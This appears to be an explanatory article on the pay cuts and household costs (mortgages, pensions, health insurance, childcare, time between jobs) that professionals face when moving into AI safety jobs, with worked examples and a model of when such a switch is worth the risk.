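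These averages also cover all subjects. Professors of computer science, law and business usually earn more than historians and are more likely to be candidates for AI safety jobs, so many of the people who could move would gain less. Some would also take jobs other than research at METR. The Center for AI Safety's policy lead earned $213,000 in 2024, which is 24 percent more than the average male full professor's nine-month salary but 7 percent less than the full-year equivalent.

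After inflation, average full-time faculty pay was 9.5 percent lower in fall 2025 than in fall 2019. Faculty who stayed at the same institution did slightly better than average in the latest year, with a raise of about 0.7 percent after inflation, according to the AAUP.

Professors give up tenure, a permanent post that a university can normally end only for serious misconduct, persistent failure to do the job, or a financial emergency. Tenure also protects their freedom to choose what to study and whom to criticize. It has no market price, but a rough calculation shows how much the security could be worth. A professor earning $172,101 a year who stays for another twenty years will earn about $3.44 million, ignoring raises. If the professor instead joins METR at $285,548 a year and can find only $100,000 a year after that job ends, the METR job would have to last nearly eight years for total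 earnings over the same period to match. If the later job paid $150,000, a little over three years would be enough.

Tenure is worth most to a professor with poor prospects outside academia, and little to a machine-learning researcher whom several companies would hire. Some universities allow a year or two of unpaid leave, so a professor can try a safety job and keep the right to return.

### The gaps side by side

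All the METR salaries in the table are for jobs in Berkeley. A dash means that the old job has no base salary or that the employer doesn't publish one.

| Old job | Place and date | Old base | Old total | Safety salary | Change in base | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff engineer, Google | California, June 2026 | $254,000 | $504,800, assuming $200,000 of shares | $285,548 (METR research) | up 12% | down 43% |
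| Median employee, Meta | Worldwide, 2025 | – | $388,200 | $285,548 (METR research) | – | down 26% |
| Senior associate, Cravath | New York, November 2026 | $455,000 | $610,000 | $296,464 (METR operations) | down 35% | down 51% |
| Equity partner, firms ranked 101–200 | US, 2025 | – | $1,207,826 | $296,464 (METR operations) | – | down 75% |
| Equity partner, top 100 firms | US, 2025 | – | $3,588,162 | $296,464 (METR operations) | – | down 92% |
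| Equity partner, Clifford Chance | London-based firm, year to April 2026 | – | £2,300,000 | £74,605 (UK institute, no allowance) | – | down 97% |
| Average securities employee | New York, 2024 | about $273,000 | $505,677 | $296,464 (METR operations) | up 9% | down 41% |
| Full professor, men's average | US, 2025–26 | $172,101 | $172,101 | $285,548 (METR research) | up 66% | up 66% |
| Full professor, women's average | US, 2025–26 | $150,245 | $150,245 | $285,548 (METR research) | up 90% | up 90% |

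The figures in the table for associates and professors are the most reliable, because they come from published pay scales and a large survey. The Google figures depend on an assumption about shares, and the securities figures are for an average employee, who is probably less senior than the people most likely to hesitate over a move.

### People who take no cut

Like professors, some civil servants can gain from the move. An American civil servant at the 2025 federal pay cap of $195,200 would earn 46 percent more at the bottom of METR's salary range for researchers. In Britain, a technical specialist earning £74,605 elsewhere in the civil service would nearly double their salary in the UK institute's top technical post, while remaining in the civil service and its pension scheme.

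Staff at other charities may also gain. Transluce's entry-level operations job started at $110,000 in April 2026, and many experienced charity managers earn less. Part-time university teachers may gain even more. The AAUP found that they earned an average of $4,093 per standard course in 2024–25, so someone teaching eight courses a year would earn about $33,000, less than a third of the Transluce salary.

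Engineers at startups often give up less cash than those at Google or Meta. Venture-backed startups offer software engineers a median base salary of $200,000, according to *As AI threatens to replace tech jobs, startups are desperate* (Fore, 2026). METR's minimum research salary is 43 percent higher, but whether the move is a raise depends on the value of the engineer's startup shares, which may turn out to be worthless. Fore also reported stock grants of $2 million to $4 million at some later-stage startups. If a $2 million grant vests over four years and keeps its value, an engineer on the median salary earns $700,000 a year and would take a 59 percent cut at METR's minimum.

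People already laid off can gain too. An engineer whose only other offer is that $200,000 startup salary would earn the same 43 percent more in cash at METR, and has already lost the unvested shares from the old job. But an engineer who could expect another job at a large technology company within a few months would still be taking a pay cut.

### Whether senior people lose the most

A common claim is that the most senior people take the largest cuts, because nonprofit pay rises less with seniority than commercial pay. Evidence from large technology companies supports this. Microsoft's leaked 2025 pay guidelines gave entry-level engineers base salaries of $83,000 to $163,600, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s Top Engineers Earn Salaries of Over $400,000*. Engineers at level 70, the "distinguished" rank, could get up to $408,000 in base salary, a bonus of up to 90 percent of that, and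 up to $1,476,000 of stock a year, for a maximum of about $2.25 million before any joining award. An engineer earning that maximum who moved to METR would take a 78 percent cut even at the top of its research pay range.

Few engineers get that far. Senior engineers at Microsoft start at level 63 and principal engineers at level 65, according to Dataconomy's *Leaked Microsoft pay docs reveal up to 408k salaries* (2025), and most people with ten to twenty years' experience are probably nearer those levels. Even so, the commercial pay scale is much steeper than METR's. The top of METR's research range is only 1.8 times the bottom, and nearly everyone in its 2024 tax filing earned similar amounts, though the filing leaves out most junior staff.

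The results for law are more mixed. A first-year associate on Cravath's terms earns $261,000 with the lowest bonuses, so taking Transluce's entry-level job, at $110,000 to $160,000, would mean a cut of between 39 and 58 percent. A senior associate who becomes METR's director of operations would take a similar cut, of 51 percent, because pay more than doubles between the junior and the senior job in both law and AI safety. The gap becomes much wider only at equity partnership.

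This assumes the safety employer gives the senior lawyer credit for experience. If it offers only an entry-level job, the senior associate's cut is 74 percent even at the top of Transluce's range. A senior person who has to start again near the bottom can lose far more than a junior colleague taking the same job, regardless of how much the nonprofit's pay rises with seniority.

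## Mortgages, dependants, pensions and health insurance

The size of a pay cut doesn't show whether someone can afford it. A law partner whose income falls by 75 percent, from $1.2 million to $296,464, may still live comfortably, while an engineer who loses 26 percent may be unable to pay for a house and two children. If the partner stays, it is because they prefer higher pay. The engineer has a financial constraint, which is a commitment or lack of cash that prevents a move they would otherwise make.

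Economists make a similar distinction when they study "job lock", in which workers stay in a job to keep their health insurance. *Job Lock Literature Review* (2006) excludes employees who would like to switch but stay because their current compensation is too high, since they have chosen more money over a more satisfying job.

A household can find out which case it is in by adding up the costs it can't cut and comparing the total with take-home pay on the new salary. The answer depends partly on how long the household has to adjust. Few families can get out of a mortgage in a month, but most could sell the house within a year or two, so some who say they can't afford the pay cut could afford it if they sold the house. Savings also matter, since a household with $1 million invested can cover a shortfall of $10,000 a year for decades.

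### Mortgages

American lenders usually look at the share of a borrower's gross monthly pay that would go on the mortgage, property tax, home insurance and other debts. Limits between 43 and 50 percent are common. If pay falls from $350,000 to $200,000 and the limit is 43 percent, the maximum for these monthly payments falls from about $12,540 to $7,170. If property tax, insurance and student loans take $2,000 of that in both cases, the remainder would support a 30-year mortgage at 6.5 percent of about $1.67 million before the pay cut and $817,000 after it. Borrowing power falls by 51 percent, more than the 43 percent fall in pay, because the other bills stay the same.

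British lenders more often start from a multiple of salary, typically around 4.5, and then check the household's budget. That multiple gives a loan of £652,500 on the UK AI Security Institute's top technical salary of £145,000, and about £335,700 on the £74,605 base without the technical allowance.

These limits apply to new loans. A lender can't call in an existing mortgage just because the borrower now earns less, as long as the borrower keeps up the payments. Many Americans have a rate fixed for 30 years, so a pay cut doesn't change their payment. It becomes a problem if the new job is in Berkeley and they have to buy another house there, on a lower income and at today's interest rates.

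Most fixed mortgage rates in Britain last two or five years, so a borrower who can afford the payments just after a pay cut may not be able to afford them when the fix ends. Suppose a London lawyer fixed at 2 percent in 2021 and now owes £600,000 with 25 years left. The payment has been about £2,540 a month. On a salary of £74,605, the lawyer would take home about £4,210 a month after tax and pension contributions, and the mortgage would use 60 percent of that. When the fix ends, a new one at 4.5 percent would cost £3,340 a month, or 79 percent of take-home pay. If the lawyer did nothing and the loan moved to the lender's standard variable rate, at say 7.5 percent, the payment would be £4,430, which is more than the lawyer's take-home pay.

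The lawyer can probably get the 4.5 percent deal from the existing lender. Most large British lenders let customers who are up to date with payments switch to a new fixed rate without another income check, provided they don't borrow more. Moving to a new lender would be much harder, because it may run a full check and £600,000 is eight times the lawyer's new salary. Extending the term would lower the payments but increase the total interest.

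Lenders also want to know how long the income will last. Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys many American mortgages, generally asks for evidence that income with an end date will continue for at least three years. A six-month or one-year research grant doesn't meet that requirement, whatever its size. Self-employed borrowers in both the US and Britain usually need two years of tax returns or accounts. British lenders tend to check how many months remain on a fixed-term contract and whether the borrower's earlier contracts were renewed. Someone who leaves Google to live on grants may therefore find it very hard to get a new mortgage for the first two years. Applicants have to disclose a pay cut they already expect, so borrowing just before resigning doesn't solve the problem.

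Research on whether mortgages keep people in place has focused on moving house rather than changing jobs. Fernando Ferreira, Joseph Gyourko and Joseph Tracy used a long-running American housing survey to compare owners who owed more than their homes were worth with other owners. Their 2011 update, a reply to criticism from Sam Schulhofer-Wohl (2011), found that the first group was 30 percent less likely to move, and that each extra $1,000 a year in mortgage or property-tax costs from moving cut mobility by 10 to 16 percent. Schulhofer-Wohl had used the same survey and found that owners with negative equity were slightly more likely to move once he included moves that the original analysis had dropped. The dispute is mainly about which moves count as permanent.

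Evidence on interest rates is stronger. Julia Fonseca and Lu Liu (2024) used American credit records to compare people who had taken out mortgages at slightly different times, and so at different rates. When market rates rose by one percentage point relative to the rate a borrower had locked in, borrowers were 9 percent less likely to move overall and 16 percent less likely between 2022 and 2024. Fewer people also entered or left self-employment, which is the closest situation in these studies to that of a researcher living on grants.

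### Children, partners and parents

Childcare is often a family's largest cost after housing, and in England a pay cut can make it cheaper. Working parents of children from nine months old can get 30 free hours a week during term time, which the government has valued at an average of £7,500 a year, but only if neither parent's adjusted income is above £100,000. A lawyer who goes from £150,000 to £74,605 would gain the free hours if the other parent also qualifies, but an engineer who takes the institute's top technical job at £145,000 would not gain them without paying a lot into a pension.

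School costs can be hard to cut quickly. Private schools often require a term's notice, and American ones may hold parents to a full year's fees. Parents who rely on a good state school have usually paid more for their house because of it, so selling the house may mean changing schools. The US formula for federal college aid uses income from two years earlier, so a pay cut in 2026 won't affect the standard calculation until the 2028–29 academic year, although parents can ask the college to make an adjustment sooner.

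Separated parents may be even less able to take a pay cut. Courts set child support largely by income, but if a parent chooses a lower-paid job, a court can base the payments on what that parent could earn. A banker who takes a nonprofit job at half the pay could still owe the same support.

A partner's income is the most common protection against these financial pressures. It can cover the mortgage, and in the United States the partner's employer may insure the whole family. But the partner's job can also prevent a move. If an engineer's new job in Berkeley pays the same as the old one in Boston, but the partner has to give up a $120,000 job to go, the household loses $120,000 a year even though the engineer has taken no pay cut.

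Care of ageing parents tends to fall on people in their forties and fifties, who have the most experience. The median American assisted-living place cost $70,800 a year in 2024, according to a survey by the insurer Genworth's CareScout business. Families don't always pay the full amount, but someone who contributes half pays about $35,000 a year with no known end date. People who provide the care themselves may be unable to relocate, or to spend weeks at a time inside a lab, which METR's forensics job can require.

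### Pensions

Pensions can make a pay cut smaller than it looks, but they don't help with this year's bills.

Most private employers now pay into a defined-contribution scheme, an investment account in the employee's name. The employee gets whatever the account is worth at retirement. In a defined-benefit scheme, the employer bears the investment risk. The main British civil service scheme, called alpha, adds 2.32 percent of pensionable pay to the member's yearly pension for each year of work and increases the pension in line with prices. A member on £74,605 earns a pension of about £1,730 a year from state pension age after one year of work, and about £8,650 a year after five.

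Suppose a London policy lawyer earning £100,000, with a 5 percent employer pension contribution, moves to the UK institute on £74,605. Salary falls by 25 percent, but salary and employer pension contributions together fall by only about 8 percent, from £105,000 to about £96,200, because the government contributes 28.97 percent.

The same defined-benefit pension is worth more to an experienced employee than to a recent graduate, because the older person will start collecting it much sooner. Suppose a 55-year-old and a 30-year-old on the same salary each earn £1,730 of yearly pension. If an inflation-proof income costs about £20 for every £1 a year, a figure that changes with interest rates, buying that pension at retirement would take roughly £35,000. The 30-year-old's own investments would have decades to grow to that sum, so the pension is worth less to them today.

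It does leave them with less cash, since members at this salary also contribute about 7 percent. A household that needs the money now can choose partnership, a defined-contribution alternative in which the government contributes between 8 and 14.75 percent depending on age and the employee doesn't have to contribute anything.

The American federal scheme is less generous. For each year worked, most new employees earn an annual pension of 1 percent of their average salary over their three best-paid years. The government also contributes up to 5 percent of salary to a savings plan. Five years at the 2025 pay cap of $195,200 would earn a pension of $9,760 a year. Employees who leave before five years don't qualify for the pension and get only a refund of their own contributions. For a banker or engineer planning two years in government, METR's 8 percent match could well be worth more.

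Leaving a defined-benefit scheme can also be costly. A 50-year-old professor at an American state university might have 20 years' service and a salary of $150,000, in a scheme that pays 2 percent of final salary for each year of service. That professor has earned a pension of $60,000 a year from age 62. Many such schemes don't adjust that figure for inflation after a member leaves. Without adjustment, and with 3 percent annual inflation, it would be worth about $42,000 in today's money when payments began. If the professor stayed, the $60,000 already earned would rise with each raise.

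Two studies from 1993 disagree about whether losses like this keep people in their jobs. Steven Allen, Robert Clark and Ann McDermed found that the pension loss from leaving early was the main reason for low turnover in American jobs with pensions. Alan Gustman and Thomas Steinmeier found turnover just as low in jobs with defined-contribution plans, which people can take with them when they leave. They concluded that jobs with pensions pay better than the alternatives. If they are right, much of what looks like the effect of pension losses is people staying because the job pays well.

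Some people in AI safety put little value on a pension. *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity* (Esposito, 2026) reports that Nate Soares, who puts the chance of AI destroying humanity above 50 percent, has stopped paying into a retirement account. Someone who shares this view would treat the lawyer's 8 percent cut as a 25 percent one.

### Health insurance in the United States

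Most working-age Americans get health insurance through an employer, which typically pays most of the cost. In 2026, the average annual premium is $28,303 for a family and $9,804 for a single person (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Employer-sponsored health insurance family premiums now average over $28,000*). Workers with family cover pay an average of $7,471 of the premium, up 9 percent in a year (KFF, 2026, *Workers Now Pay $7,471 on Average Annually for Family Health Coverage*), and employers pay the other $20,832.

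Employers vary around that average. Family premiums are especially burdensome for workers at firms with fewer than 200 staff, and nearly all safety nonprofits, including METR, are below that size. One nonprofit that lists "medical insurance" might charge an employee with children $10,000 a year more than another that lists the same benefit, so a candidate with a family should ask for the premium in dollars.

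People on grants usually buy health insurance through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. Until the end of 2025, a federal subsidy capped what they paid for a benchmark plan at 8.5 percent of income, even at high incomes. The subsidy now stops at four times the federal poverty level, according to KFF's *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment* (2026). For 2026 plans, that limit is $62,600 for a single person and $128,600 for a family of four.

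Most mid-career incomes are above those limits. A family of four on $200,000 would have paid at most $17,000 for the benchmark plan in 2025. If that plan costs as much as the average employer plan, the family now pays $28,303. A single researcher on a $50,000 grant still gets some help.

Many people just above the cut-off appear to have given up their cover. Sign-ups among those earning between four and five times the poverty level fell by 44 percent. This group made up only 3 percent of marketplace sign-ups in 2025, but KFF attributes 27 percent of the overall fall to it. Others kept their insurance but chose plans with lower premiums that cover less, and the average deductible, the amount a patient pays before most cover begins, rose by 37 percent to $3,786.

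The cut-off still applies to 2027 plans, and changing jobs partway through the year can now be expensive. The subsidy depends on income for the whole calendar year, and the government no longer limits how much of an overpayment people have to return (Gaba, *Navigating TrumpCare 2.0*, 2026). Suppose a single researcher lives on a grant from January to August and receives a subsidy of $400 a month. In September, METR hires them at $285,548 a year. Four months of that salary is about $95,000, which puts their income for the year well above the limit, so they owe back all $3,200. The cost also depends on where the person lives, because some states are trying to make up for the lost subsidies with their own money (KFF, *9 Things to Watch for the 2027 ACA Open Enrollment Period*, 2026).

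### Whether insurance keeps people in their jobs

The best-known evidence for job lock comes from Brigitte Madrian's *Employment-Based Health Insurance and Job Mobility* (1994). Madrian used a 1987 survey of American households to compare married men who had other health cover, often through their wives, with those who didn't. If people stay in jobs to keep their insurance, men who would lose their only cover should leave less often. Men with insured wives might differ in other ways, so Madrian made the same comparison among men whose jobs didn't provide insurance. Madrian estimated that job lock cut voluntary departures by 25 percent, from 16 percent of workers a year to 12 percent. At those rates, the average wait before leaving rises from about six years to about eight.

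A second study that year, by Jonathan Gruber and Madrian, avoided the problem of comparing different kinds of couples by using state laws, which the workers had no part in choosing. These laws let people keep their employer's insurance for a time after leaving. The Incidental Economist's *Job lock* reports that the laws raised turnover by 10 percent. Gruber and Madrian treated this as a minimum because people who left had to pay the high premiums themselves.

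Other studies found that health insurance had much less effect on job changes. Holtz-Eakin (1994), in *Health Insurance Provision and Labor Market Efficiency*, found little evidence that it interferes with them in the United States or Germany. *The Impact of Employer-Provided Health Insurance on Dynamic Employment Transitions* reports that most earlier studies found 20 to 40 percent fewer job changes, while a few found no effect. It then follows men over several years, using data on whether their employers offered insurance and whether the men took it, and accounts for differences between the men that surveys don't record. It found no job lock among married men, the group in which Madrian had found it, and a 10 to 15 percent reduction in job changes among unmarried men.

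This result is strange if insurance is the cause, since married men usually have more people to insure. Perhaps men who expect to change jobs first make sure that their wives have cover. The wife's insurance would then be a sign of the coming move rather than the reason for it, and the early comparison would have overstated the effect.

All these studies also predate 2014, when the Affordable Care Act stopped insurers from refusing people who were already ill or charging them more. Before then, a parent with a sick child could be unable to replace an employer's plan at any price, whereas now the obstacle is the premium. Someone who leaves Google for METR moves from one employer's plan to another and probably faces little job lock, but someone who leaves for a grant faces more. Robert Fairlie, Kanika Kapur and Susan Gates (2011) found that business ownership jumps at 65, when Americans become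 eligible for Medicare, which suggests that insurance deters some people from working for themselves.

### Student loans

The US Public Service Loan Forgiveness program forgives the remaining federal student debt of borrowers who make 120 monthly payments while working full time for a qualifying employer. Safety nonprofits that are registered charities generally qualify, as do public universities and federal agencies, but frontier labs that are ordinary companies don't.

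The scheme forgives a lot of debt for borrowers on low salaries but often none for those on high ones. For example, a single borrower might owe $150,000 at 7 percent, on a plan that sets payments at 10 percent of income above one and a half times the poverty level. On $110,000, the bottom of Transluce's range for its entry-level job, payments would be about $8,600 a year. That wouldn't cover the interest, so after ten years the government would forgive about $169,000. On METR's minimum research salary of $285,548, the formula would give about $26,200 a year. But the plan caps payments at the amount that clears the debt in ten years, about $20,900 a year, so there would be nothing left to forgive.

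Payments made while working for a bank or law firm don't count towards the 120, so a lawyer who moves after eight years in practice starts from zero.

Debt seems to affect people's choice of job even when it costs them nothing. Erica Field (2009) studied a lottery at New York University's law school. One group took out loans, which the school would repay if they went into public-interest law. The other group got free tuition, which they would have to pay back if they went into other work. The two offers were worth the same amount, but students with free tuition were 36 to 45 percent more likely to take public-interest jobs. Jesse Rothstein and Cecilia Rouse (2011) studied a selective university that replaced loans with grants, and similarly found that graduates with debt chose better-paid jobs and were less likely to choose low-paid public-interest work. Field's result is hard to explain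 as a financial constraint, because both groups could afford the same jobs, so many students apparently just disliked being in debt.

Clearing student loans made it possible for Jen Baik to leave a product operations job at Google, but it didn't lead to a job in AI safety. Baik's *A Plea to the Laid-off, from an ex-Googler* urges laid-off technology workers to apply for safety jobs alongside their normal job search. Baik reports rejections from "countless" AI safety organizations, and disappointment among more than 70 people Baik has coached through the same career change. Baik had funding from Coefficient Giving to organize an effective-altruism community in San Francisco, but gave "TBD" as the next step.

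### One household, from $350,000 to $200,000

A hypothetical family shows how these costs combine. One parent earns $350,000 in salary and shares and is considering a nonprofit job that pays $200,000. The other parent looks after their two children and has no paid work. They live in Washington State, which doesn't tax wages at this level, and in 2021 they took out a 30-year mortgage of $700,000 at 3 percent. The calculations use federal taxes at 2026 rates and ignore a tax saving of less than $2,000 a year on health premiums.

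| Per year | Old job | New job |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $350,000 | $200,000 |
| Income tax, after child tax credit | $57,068 | $21,940 |
| Payroll taxes | $17,414 | $14,339 |
| **Take-home pay** | **$275,518** | **$163,721** |
| Mortgage | $35,415 | $35,415 |
| Property tax and home insurance | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Health premiums | $7,471 | $7,471 |
| Part-time preschool | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Student loans | $12,000 | $12,000 |
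| Food, utilities and transport | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| **Left over** | **$148,632** | **$36,835** |

Pay falls by 43 percent and take-home pay by 41 percent, but the money left after fixed costs falls by 75 percent, to $36,835. That has to cover retirement saving, clothes, holidays, dentists and a new roof. The parents might reasonably decide against such a large change in how the family lives, but that would be a preference, because they can still pay their bills.

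A salary of about $149,000 would just cover these costs. Most of Transluce's $110,000 to $160,000 range is below that.

The next table changes one thing at a time and keeps everything else as it was in the new job.

| Change | Left over per year |
|---|---|
| None | $36,835 |
| Salary is METR's research minimum, $285,548 | $101,163 |
| Other parent takes an $80,000 job and childcare rises by $28,000 | $64,117 |
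| Student loans already paid off | $48,835 |
| Mortgage rate is 6.5 percent | about $24,000 |
| Family pays the full average health premium | $16,003 |
| Salary is $160,000 | $7,734 |
| A grandparent's care costs $40,000 | –$3,165 |
| Both children attend private school at $30,000 each | –$23,165 |
| Salary is $110,000 | –$29,741 |

The other parent's $80,000 salary leaves the family only about $27,300 better off after about $24,700 in taxes and $28,000 in childcare. The mortgage result includes about $4,900 of tax relief on the extra interest. A family in California would start with roughly $10,000 a year less because of state taxes, and would probably have a larger mortgage.

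Two of the milder changes together can strain the family's budget as much as a severe one. With a 6.5 percent mortgage and the full health premium, the family has about $3,200 left, so replacing a broken boiler would put it in debt. A family that bought its house in 2023 and wants to live on a grant could be in that position, while a family with the same income, a 2021 mortgage and an employer's health plan could make the move.

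Care for the grandparent and school fees both produce a shortfall. The grandparent needs care whatever job the parent takes, so that shortfall is a constraint unless savings or relatives can cover it. The school fees are a constraint until the contract ends. After that, paying them is a choice, though parents whose child is finally happy at school may not see it that way.

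## The cost of the months between jobs

The family in the last example could live on a nonprofit salary of $200,000, but someone has to get the job first. People who move into AI safety often spend months studying, applying and doing unpaid projects, and some never get an offer. A person who takes home $20,000 a month would lose $120,000 in six months without pay, slightly more than the family would lose in take-home pay during a full year in the new job.

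### What applicants and employers described

The most detailed evidence comes from an interview study published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. It is a sequel to *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline*, which drew on interviews with staff at safety organizations and found that personal connections were the most reliable way into operations and management jobs. The sequel draws on 25 new interviews, 18 with experienced professionals who had made a serious effort to enter the field and seven with organization leaders and talent practitioners, who help recruit and place candidates.

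The professionals averaged 15 years' experience, in fields such as law, technology, government and healthcare. Thirteen described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Others kept working and used their evenings and weekends for the career change, and most reported spending hundreds of hours on activities such as applications, courses and conferences. Three had won transition grants or paid fellowships. Seven felt that continuing was no longer sustainable.

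Hiring can take most of a year. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The stages included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders, and a work trial. Another finished weeks of applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who wasn't familiar with their earlier submission.

Hiring is also difficult for employers. One organization received 670 applications for one special-projects post, which would take about 56 hours to read at five minutes each. Some applicants had tailored their CVs so closely to the advert that they couldn't talk about the experience they listed. Another organization found that people with impressive operations careers were "surprisingly underperformant" in work trials, so employers aren't always wrong to reject someone with a strong CV.

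The study is good evidence that long and expensive searches happen, but it doesn't give a success rate, and seven out of 18 is not an estimate of how many people give up. The sample is small and self-selected, since most of the professionals came forward because of the first article. It also mixes people who had already found safety work with people still trying. Someone who got a job within a month has little reason to answer a call for views on hiring problems, and someone who gave up two years ago may never see it.

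*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) is a first-hand account of a similar search by a freelance web designer who treated paid work as a side project for six months. Marais redesigned one safety organization's events page and another's whole website for free, took a course and went to a conference, and by June had promising leads but no contract. One person who replied to the account had been unemployed for 15 months, and had spent more than six of them looking for an operations job in AI safety or a similar field. Another had a mentor who was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need for an income.

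### How long the money lasts

Runway is the number of months a household can meet its costs from savings and other income. It equals savings divided by the monthly shortfall, which is monthly costs minus any monthly income that will continue.

The family in the last section had fixed costs of about $126,900 a year with an employer's health plan. If the working parent resigned and the family paid the full average premium, those costs would rise to about $147,700 a year, or $12,310 a month. Savings of $100,000 would last just over eight months. If the other parent found work that brought in $4,000 a month after tax and extra childcare, the savings would last twelve months.

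Only money the family can get at should count as savings. Vested shares count, less any tax on selling them, but unvested shares don't. Americans who take money out of a retirement account before age 59½ usually pay a 10 percent penalty on top of income tax, so $100,000 there covers far fewer months of expenses than $100,000 in the bank.

The search for safety work also has to end while there are enough savings left to cover finding another ordinary job. If finding one would take three months, a family with eight months of savings can look for safety work for only five. The eight-stage hiring process described above took three months longer than that.

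Todd (2015), in *Why even our readers should save enough to live for 6-24 months*, gives the example of someone with $10,000 who spends $1,000 a month. Their money would last ten months, or twenty if they could move in with their parents and halve their costs. Todd was writing for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity with many young readers. At the costs above, a couple with two children and a mortgage would need about $74,000 for six months and about $295,000 for two years.

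### A model of a move that may fail

MacKinlay's *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* treats a career change as a gamble. A person leaves work for a limited time to apply for AI safety jobs, and returns to their old job if they don't get one in that time. The model has six inputs, and the table lists their values for a hypothetical engineer who takes home $20,000 a month.

| Input | Meaning | Engineer's value |
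|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of a year out of work | $240,000 |
| L | Longest time the person will spend trying | 0.5 years |
| r | Applications a year | 24 |
| p | Chance that one application leads to a job | Unknown |
| G | Yearly gain if the move succeeds | $100,000 |
| d | Discount rate, at which future gains lose value | 20% a year |

The cost of the months between jobs is the take-home pay the engineer loses. Rent and food aren't an extra cost, because the engineer would pay for them anyway.

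In the model, the yearly gain from moving is the change in after-tax pay plus the dollar value of the good the person expects to do. The safety job would pay this engineer $60,000 a year less after tax, but they value doing the work at $160,000 a year, which leaves a gain of $100,000. An engineer who valued the work at less than $60,000 a year would lose by moving even if the job offer were certain.

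The expected value of the attempt is:

Expected value = [rp × G ÷ d − c] × [1 − e^(−(rp + d)L)] ÷ (rp + d)

The first bracket compares what a year of searching brings in with what it costs. The engineer can expect rp job offers a year, and each is worth G ÷ d, or $500,000. The rest of the formula is the expected length of the search, with later months counting for slightly less. It is always positive, so the attempt is worth making only if the first bracket is positive too. Setting that bracket to zero gives the break-even chance for each application:

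Break-even p = c × d ÷ (r × G)

For the engineer, the break-even chance of success per application is 2 percent. At two applications a month, each one costs $10,000 in lost pay, and a 2 percent chance of something worth $500,000 is also worth $10,000.

An engineer with exactly that chance will probably fail, because twelve applications over six months give about a 21 percent chance of at least one offer. An engineer who gets no offer loses $120,000. In MacKinlay's example, too, a software engineer who cares a lot about the work can reasonably take a gamble that will probably fail.

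The break-even chance depends heavily on the inputs. If the engineer values the work at $110,000 a year instead of $160,000, the yearly gain halves and the break-even chance doubles to 4 percent. A higher discount rate also raises it. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is close, and expects safety work to matter for only about two more years, might use a rate of 50 percent and would then need a 5 percent chance to break even. But they might also think each of those years matters more, which would lower the figure.

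The length of the search, L, doesn't appear in the break-even formula, so it doesn't affect whether the gamble is a good one. A longer search only increases the expected gain or loss. In practice, savings still limit who can take part, because an engineer with enough to cover two months can't make a six-month attempt, however good the odds.

The model also treats every dollar as equally valuable, but a $120,000 loss that is unpleasant for someone with $2 million may ruin someone with $150,000. Most households should therefore want better odds than the formula requires.

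The most doubtful assumption may be that the engineer can get the old job back. If finding equivalent work after a failed attempt took another three months without pay, the break-even chance would rise from 2 percent to about 2.8 percent. An employer that grants unpaid leave removes this risk.

### Why applicants don't know their chances

An applicant can work out most of the inputs alone, but not p, which depends on how many other people apply and how good they are. If all 670 applicants for the special-projects post had been equally likely to get it, each would have had a 0.15 percent chance. But one hiring manager in the interview study routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready to advance, and someone in such a group might have about a 5 percent chance. The engineer's break-even figure lies between the two, so the decision depends on whether they would be in that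 stronger group, which they probably can't tell.

Rejections might help them find out, but seven of the interviewees complained about the lack of feedback. Without it, applicants can't tell whether they lacked a skill, applied at a bad time, or lost the job to somebody the employer already knew. MacKinlay wants employers to publish how many people apply, reach interview and receive offers for each type of job, and to tell rejected candidates roughly where they ranked. This would probably take employers less time than applicants now spend guessing.

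Published odds of acceptance would need regular updates. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Someone applying at the end of that period couldn't reliably judge their chances from the experience of a friend who got in at the start.

The formula also assumes that each application's outcome is independent, though someone who is wrong for one safety job is often wrong for the next. Suppose the engineer has a one-in-five chance of being a strong candidate. Strong candidates get 10 percent of the jobs they apply for, and other candidates get none. The average chance of an offer is still 2 percent per application, but the chance of at least one offer from twelve applications falls from 21 percent to 14 percent. After twelve rejections,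 the chance that the engineer is a strong candidate is only about 7 percent, so they should probably stop applying.

### Applying before resigning

Most of the cost in the model comes from resigning. If the engineer keeps the old job, applies once a month for a year, and values the lost evenings and weekends at $2,000 a month, the break-even chance falls from 2 percent to 0.4 percent. The table compares the two plans, with twelve applications in each.

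| Chance per application | Chance of at least one offer | Resign and apply for six months | Stay and apply for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | –$54,000 | +$31,000 |
| 2% | 21% | $0 | +$78,000 |
| 4% | 38% | +$91,000 | +$157,000 |

Staying in work is better in every row, even though any new job starts later. It also reduces the cost of failure from $120,000 in lost pay to $24,000 worth of spare time.

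The comparison assumes that an application is equally likely to succeed whether or not the applicant has resigned. Full-time study or a serious research project might improve the odds. But to match an employed applicant with a 1 percent chance, the engineer who resigned would need a chance of about 2.6 percent. Six months of study might be enough for a programmer who already understands machine learning and lacks only a published result. It seems less likely to be enough for a manager whose main problem is being unknown in the field.

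MacKinlay advises applying for a few jobs before leaving the current one. Baik similarly advises laid-off technology workers to consider grants, fellowships and conferences only after getting interviews or some other real sign of a good fit. The attempt costs these workers less, since they have no salary to give up until they turn down another offer.

Some people can't do enough to move into AI safety while employed. A software engineer who replied to Marais volunteers for a group working on AI and animals but struggles to contribute much alongside a full-time job. The engineer would happily take a large pay cut to do the work full time, but isn't willing to do the huge amount of work needed to get a paid post. Parents of young children may have no free evenings. Work tests that last several days and require travel can also use up much of an American worker's annual leave.

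Employers could make it easier for candidates to test their fit without resigning. Mark Aiken, who also replied to Marais, proposed short contracts for defined work such as a communications strategy or a review of legal templates. The employer gets something useful, and both sides learn whether they want to continue. Ben West, who hires generalists, was sceptical of the common advice to write publicly and thought applicants should instead show success at the work they want to do. A short paid contract would be one way to show this.

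### Grants that pay for the search

A grant reduces the cost of the attempt. If the hypothetical engineer received $10,000 a month while looking for a job, the cost and the chance of success needed to break even would both halve.

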